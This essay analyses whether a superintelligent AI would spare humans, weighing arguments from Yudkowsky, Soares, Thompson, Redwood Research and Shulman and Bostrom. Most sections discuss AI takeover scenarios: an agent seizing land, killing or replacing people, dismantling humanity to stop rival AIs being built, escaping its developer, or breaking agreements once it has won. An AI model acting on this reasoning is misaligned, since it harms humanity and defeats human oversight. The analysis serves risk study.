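Contracts and price caps protect a small user only from buyers who have to pay. A growth-maximizing agent stronger than every government could seize a power station or a field, and no court could make it return the property. Whether it would seize the property depends on its goals, what it would lose in the process, and what it could gain by leaving its neighbours in place. No such agent exists, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and comparisons with history.

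### The case for separation

Optimists argue that machines will find Earth a poor place to live and space a good one. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, Schmidhuber (2017) predicts that self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond will transform the solar system, then the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He expects most AIs to find space more interesting than life on Earth, but he thinks some will stay fascinated with life, at least as long as they don't fully understand it.

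The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no reason for violence. Humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one planet, while AIs will have the entire universe. He thinks they will leave Earth for good, much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley. But Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania, which the valley runs through, have around 250 million people today, so humans did not abandon the region. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, and doesn't explain why they would stop there.

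The forum essay *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, might leave people's share alone because it would come to value resources that people have no use for. The essay gives these resources nonsense names such as "hyperwaffles" because we couldn't understand them anyway. The two economies would gradually separate until people felt as if superintelligence had never happened. If both sides wanted the same material, the superintelligence would find it easier to collect it in space than to fight for it, since Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass.

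The author accepts that this could fail if the superintelligence ran short of resources early on, if something irreplaceable existed only where humans live, or if its goals required things humans use. In reply to a reader, the author also agrees that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all.

Earth has about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, and nearly all the rest is in the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. But digging up rock is much easier than lifting gas out of a star, and Earth has about half the remaining mass if we exclude the Sun and the giant planets. The whole asteroid belt has about one 2,500th of Earth's mass. An agent could find almost unlimited sunlight elsewhere, but Earth and Venus would be its two largest nearby supplies of rock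 and metal.

Earth's gravity offers some protection, because taking the whole planet apart would use about 20 times as much energy per kilogram as taking the Moon apart. A sensible agent would therefore start with the Moon. The protection is only temporary, because an agent that controlled the Sun's whole output could collect enough energy in about a week to dismantle Earth.

### The sunlight argument

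In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replies that the size of the solar system gives an agent no reason to spare a small part of it. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it.

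We can check the fraction by dividing the area of Earth's disc, πr², by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit, 4πd². This simplifies to (r/2d)². Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is 149.6 million, so the fraction is

(6,371 / 299,200,000)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying by $170 billion gives $77, as Yudkowsky says.

A simple hole would cost much more than this, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and sends us light from its entire disc. If the collectors were halfway between the Sun and Earth, a hole that kept the whole Sun in view would have to be about 700,000 kilometres wide. It would let out 12,000 times as much light as Earth catches, worth about $940,000 on Arnault's scale. More collectors, placed nearer Earth and beyond it, could catch most of the light that missed Earth, bringing the cost back towards $77.

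The agent's waste heat would also be a problem. The infrared from its collectors would be about as strong at Earth as sunlight is now. With sunlight also coming through the hole, Earth would receive roughly twice its present energy and overheat. To prevent this, the agent would have to want to build a large infrared shade for Earth.

Yudkowsky's main point doesn't depend on the exact sum. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but being rich doesn't make him want it. If a superintelligence did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them, because the 800 gigawatts that run all human bodies are about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

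This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the small size of the share. It doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't want to spare humans, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate argument.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect land

Humans might hope to trade something for their sunlight, since comparative advantage lets even a party that is better at producing everything gain from trade. MIRI's essay illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

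Suppose Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia needs 26 hours without trade and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

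The result compares trade only with no trade and leaves out conquest. Suppose the land and sunlight that support Sylvania's 50 hours of work could instead support 50 hours of work by Freedonia's machines. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while taking the land gains it 50, minus the work that the conquest and the machines require. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners would sell.

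A purely selfish neighbour will therefore leave a weaker party's land alone only if it gains more from trading with the people there than it would from using the land itself, minus whatever it would lose in taking it. On the earlier figures, one person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of crops. Solar panels on the same land would power two 10-kilowatt servers. For the agent to keep that person for their work alone, they would have to produce more for it than the two servers would after it had paid for the servers and panels.

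### Why Earth's resources would come first

Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to begin on Earth, where it would get its first chips, power stations and rockets. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* places humans at "ground zero" because the simplest way to reach those solar systems would be to use Earth's resources first.

Living things are one resource a far stronger agent could use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it. He gives the figure from memory, and it is about right for the average square metre of land. All life on Earth contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The value of that energy to an agent depends on the agent's size.

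| The agent's power use | How long burning all life on Earth would supply it |
|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 32 years |
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | 33 hours |
| The Sun's whole output | 50 microseconds |

The biosphere would add very little to a fully grown agent's resources, but it could be a valuable store of fuel for an agent early in its growth. Earth could be the agent's main source of energy while its energy use grows from humanity's present level to all the sunlight Earth receives, which takes 13 doublings. This would take about a year if its energy use doubled every month and 13 years if it doubled every year.

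A far stronger agent could also ruin Earth without wanting anything that people use. Replying to Soares, a reader he calls Paul argues that rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate, and considers this more plausible and more important than collectors around the Sun.

An agent could avoid most of this damage by launching a small factory and growing in the asteroid belt. If Earth's industry were a million times larger than the factory, starting over in space would set the agent back about 20 doublings, or less than two years if it doubled every month. A patient agent without rivals could easily accept that delay, but it would need some reason to do so.

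The early overlap may give humans some bargaining power, because an agent that still depends on Earth's chip factories and power stations may also depend on the people who run them. The worst period for humans would begin when the agent no longer needed those people but still needed Earth.

### Thompson's model of a predatory superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that selfishness might be enough to protect humans. He considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for its paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and their position gets weaker in each of his four cases:

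- If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the superintelligence buys the zinc.
- If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient superintelligence takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.
- If people have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence taxes them, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more.
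- If it has only one chance to take anything, people produce just enough zinc for themselves. The superintelligence then either pays in advance for more or ignores them.

The third case comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. Let S be what the superintelligence gets in the first year by stealing everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who have mostly stopped producing, and T what it gets every year from a tax. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of zinc next year. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

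T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). With illustrative values of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, the superintelligence taxes people if δ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

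The mathematics is fine, but the model assumes that the zinc mostly stops coming when people stop working. Thompson justifies this by comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better uses for its thinking than mining zinc. But it could build a mining machine that needs very little intelligence. Suppose the superintelligence can steal everything, spend 20 on machines to replace the people, and get 7 a year from then on. The table shows the total value of each choice.

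| δ | Tax people | Steal and leave them | Steal and replace them | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −5.3 | Steal and leave them |
| 0.90 | 60 | 19 | 53 | Tax people |
| 0.95 | 120 | 29 | 123 | Steal and replace them |

With this added option, a moderately patient superintelligence keeps people alive, but a very patient one replaces them because it will accept a large cost now for a slightly higher income forever. So Thompson's argument that a superintelligence would be patient becomes a reason to worry.

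Thompson's other cases have a similar weakness. People can take their skills to a rival's territory or refuse to produce zinc for an agent to steal, but the agent can still take their farmland and the zinc mine. Thompson says a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it caused as a side effect. But they would need to have something it wanted, and an agent that doesn't need human products may still want the land people live on.

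Humans in this model may also survive as slaves. Thompson argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for its slaves as long as this raised their output.

A satiable AI is even easier to replace than a human worker. A stronger agent could delete it and run a copy of itself on the same server within minutes, at almost no cost. An AI that wants only to be stored is in a better position, because three hard drives cost very little and the agent might keep the file in case it proved useful.

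### Slight concern, impatience and rivalry

A superintelligence might spare humans because it cared about them a little. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably reduce the resources an AI could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Most of that loss would come from delay, because keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial growth, though probably by less than a month. Keeping people only as software copies might reduce the AI's resources by a trillionth. An agent that put even a millionth of its total concern on human survival would consider either option worthwhile.

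Paul makes the same point about people. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of causes, including characters in fiction. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a very weak preference for or against humans would matter more than that gain.

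But the same month of delay can cost some agents far more.

| Agent | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Alone, and values every year equally | Less than a billionth |
| Alone, and values each year 1% less than the one before | 0.08% |
| One of two equal rivals that both double every month | A third of its share |

In the last row, the agent that waits ends up half the size of its rival. If they later divide everything in proportion to size, it gets a third instead of half. Waiting even one day would reduce its share by about 1%. Redwood Research lists impatience and an industrial race among the reasons why slight concern might not be enough. Paul thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

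This is a serious problem for the separation argument because Schmidhuber himself expects many AIs with conflicting goals and intense competition between them. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says the laws of physics and the availability of resources will determine which kinds of AI become dominant. An AI that left the nearest resources alone could then lose to one that used them. In Thompson's model, rivals protect people because they compete for what people produce. If they compete for the land instead, each has a reason to take it first.

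Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one won't spare Earth. If each of ten superintelligences independently had a 90% chance of leaving it alone, the chance that all ten did would be only 35%, unless some of them stopped the others. Satiable AIs don't solve this by themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI escapes from OpenAI into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody, and the company considers it a failure and builds another.

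The risk of conflict could deter an attack, at least at first. By the rule from the needs list, an agent should risk everything it has for a small gain only if its chance of losing everything is smaller than the gain, measured as a fraction of what it already has. If the gain is Earth's share of the sunlight, even a one-in-a-billion chance would be too high. Paul thinks a very powerful AI could get the risk well below that using less than a trillionth of its resources.

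Leaving humans alone might also seem risky, since they could build another superintelligence. Soares thinks dismantling humanity would be easier than monitoring it closely enough to prevent this. Another reader replies that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people already use. I find the reply more convincing for an agent that already controls the solar system than for one that has just taken over, which might have few machines to spare for guards.

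Even an AI that cared about humans might not preserve them in a form they would want. *niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, so the kindness of a very different mind might be unrecognizable to us. Soares compares such an AI to people who try to preserve nature but alter it to suit their own tastes. He suspects that an AI with a slight interest in humans might replace them with something similar that it liked better.

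In a post it calls "pretty low-effort notes", Redwood Research guesses there is an 85% chance that AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because others would reward it for doing so. A reader of the post puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement. Overall, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

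### A division of 99.99% and 0.01%

People could try to agree on a division of resources before either side has won, rather than rely on an agent's kindness. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that can turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans.

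Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would think that giving digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, this split might also be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything, because the total resources would be so large. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is nearly five trillion watts per person, about two billion times what the average person uses today.

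The 90% figure is plausible but depends on how people value wealth. If they value each tenfold increase equally, going from present human energy use to the Sun's whole output takes 13.3 equally valuable steps. Giving up 99.99% of that output loses four steps, so people would keep about 70% of the benefit. With 100 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, there would be 35.3 steps and they would keep 89%. Satiable people would keep nearly all the benefit, while a growth-maximizing person would get only 0.01% of what they wanted.

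Both sides would prefer this split to a fair coin toss for everything. If getting nothing is worth 0 and getting everything is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 to each side, while the split is worth about 0.9 to humans and 0.9999 to those who favour the digital minds. Gambling on winning everything would be better for humans only if they had more than about a 90% chance of winning, and for the other side only if it had more than about a 99.99% chance.

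The agreement gets harder to keep once one side knows it has won, because a growth-maximizing agent with nothing left to fear could gain another 0.01% by breaking it. On Arnault's scale that is $17 million, compared with $77 for Earth's sunlight. Humans could reduce the temptation by asking for less. A billionth of the Sun's output would still be about twice what Earth intercepts, and the agent would gain 100,000 times less by taking it than by taking 0.01%.

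Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be harder to keep in force than to describe. Its human beneficiaries would have to rely on it indefinitely while much faster and more numerous minds changed the world around them. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to keep the agreement, and design their successors to want the same. But if each generation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of not passing on that wish, and a new generation arrived every month, the agreement would have a 50% chance of ending within 58 years.

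Designing minds to support human privileges also raises a moral problem, since many people would object if parents engineered their children's loyalties this way. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because it may have no natural default. They also compare the human share to the expensive support that societies already give to elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it, although their designers would have chosen that preference.
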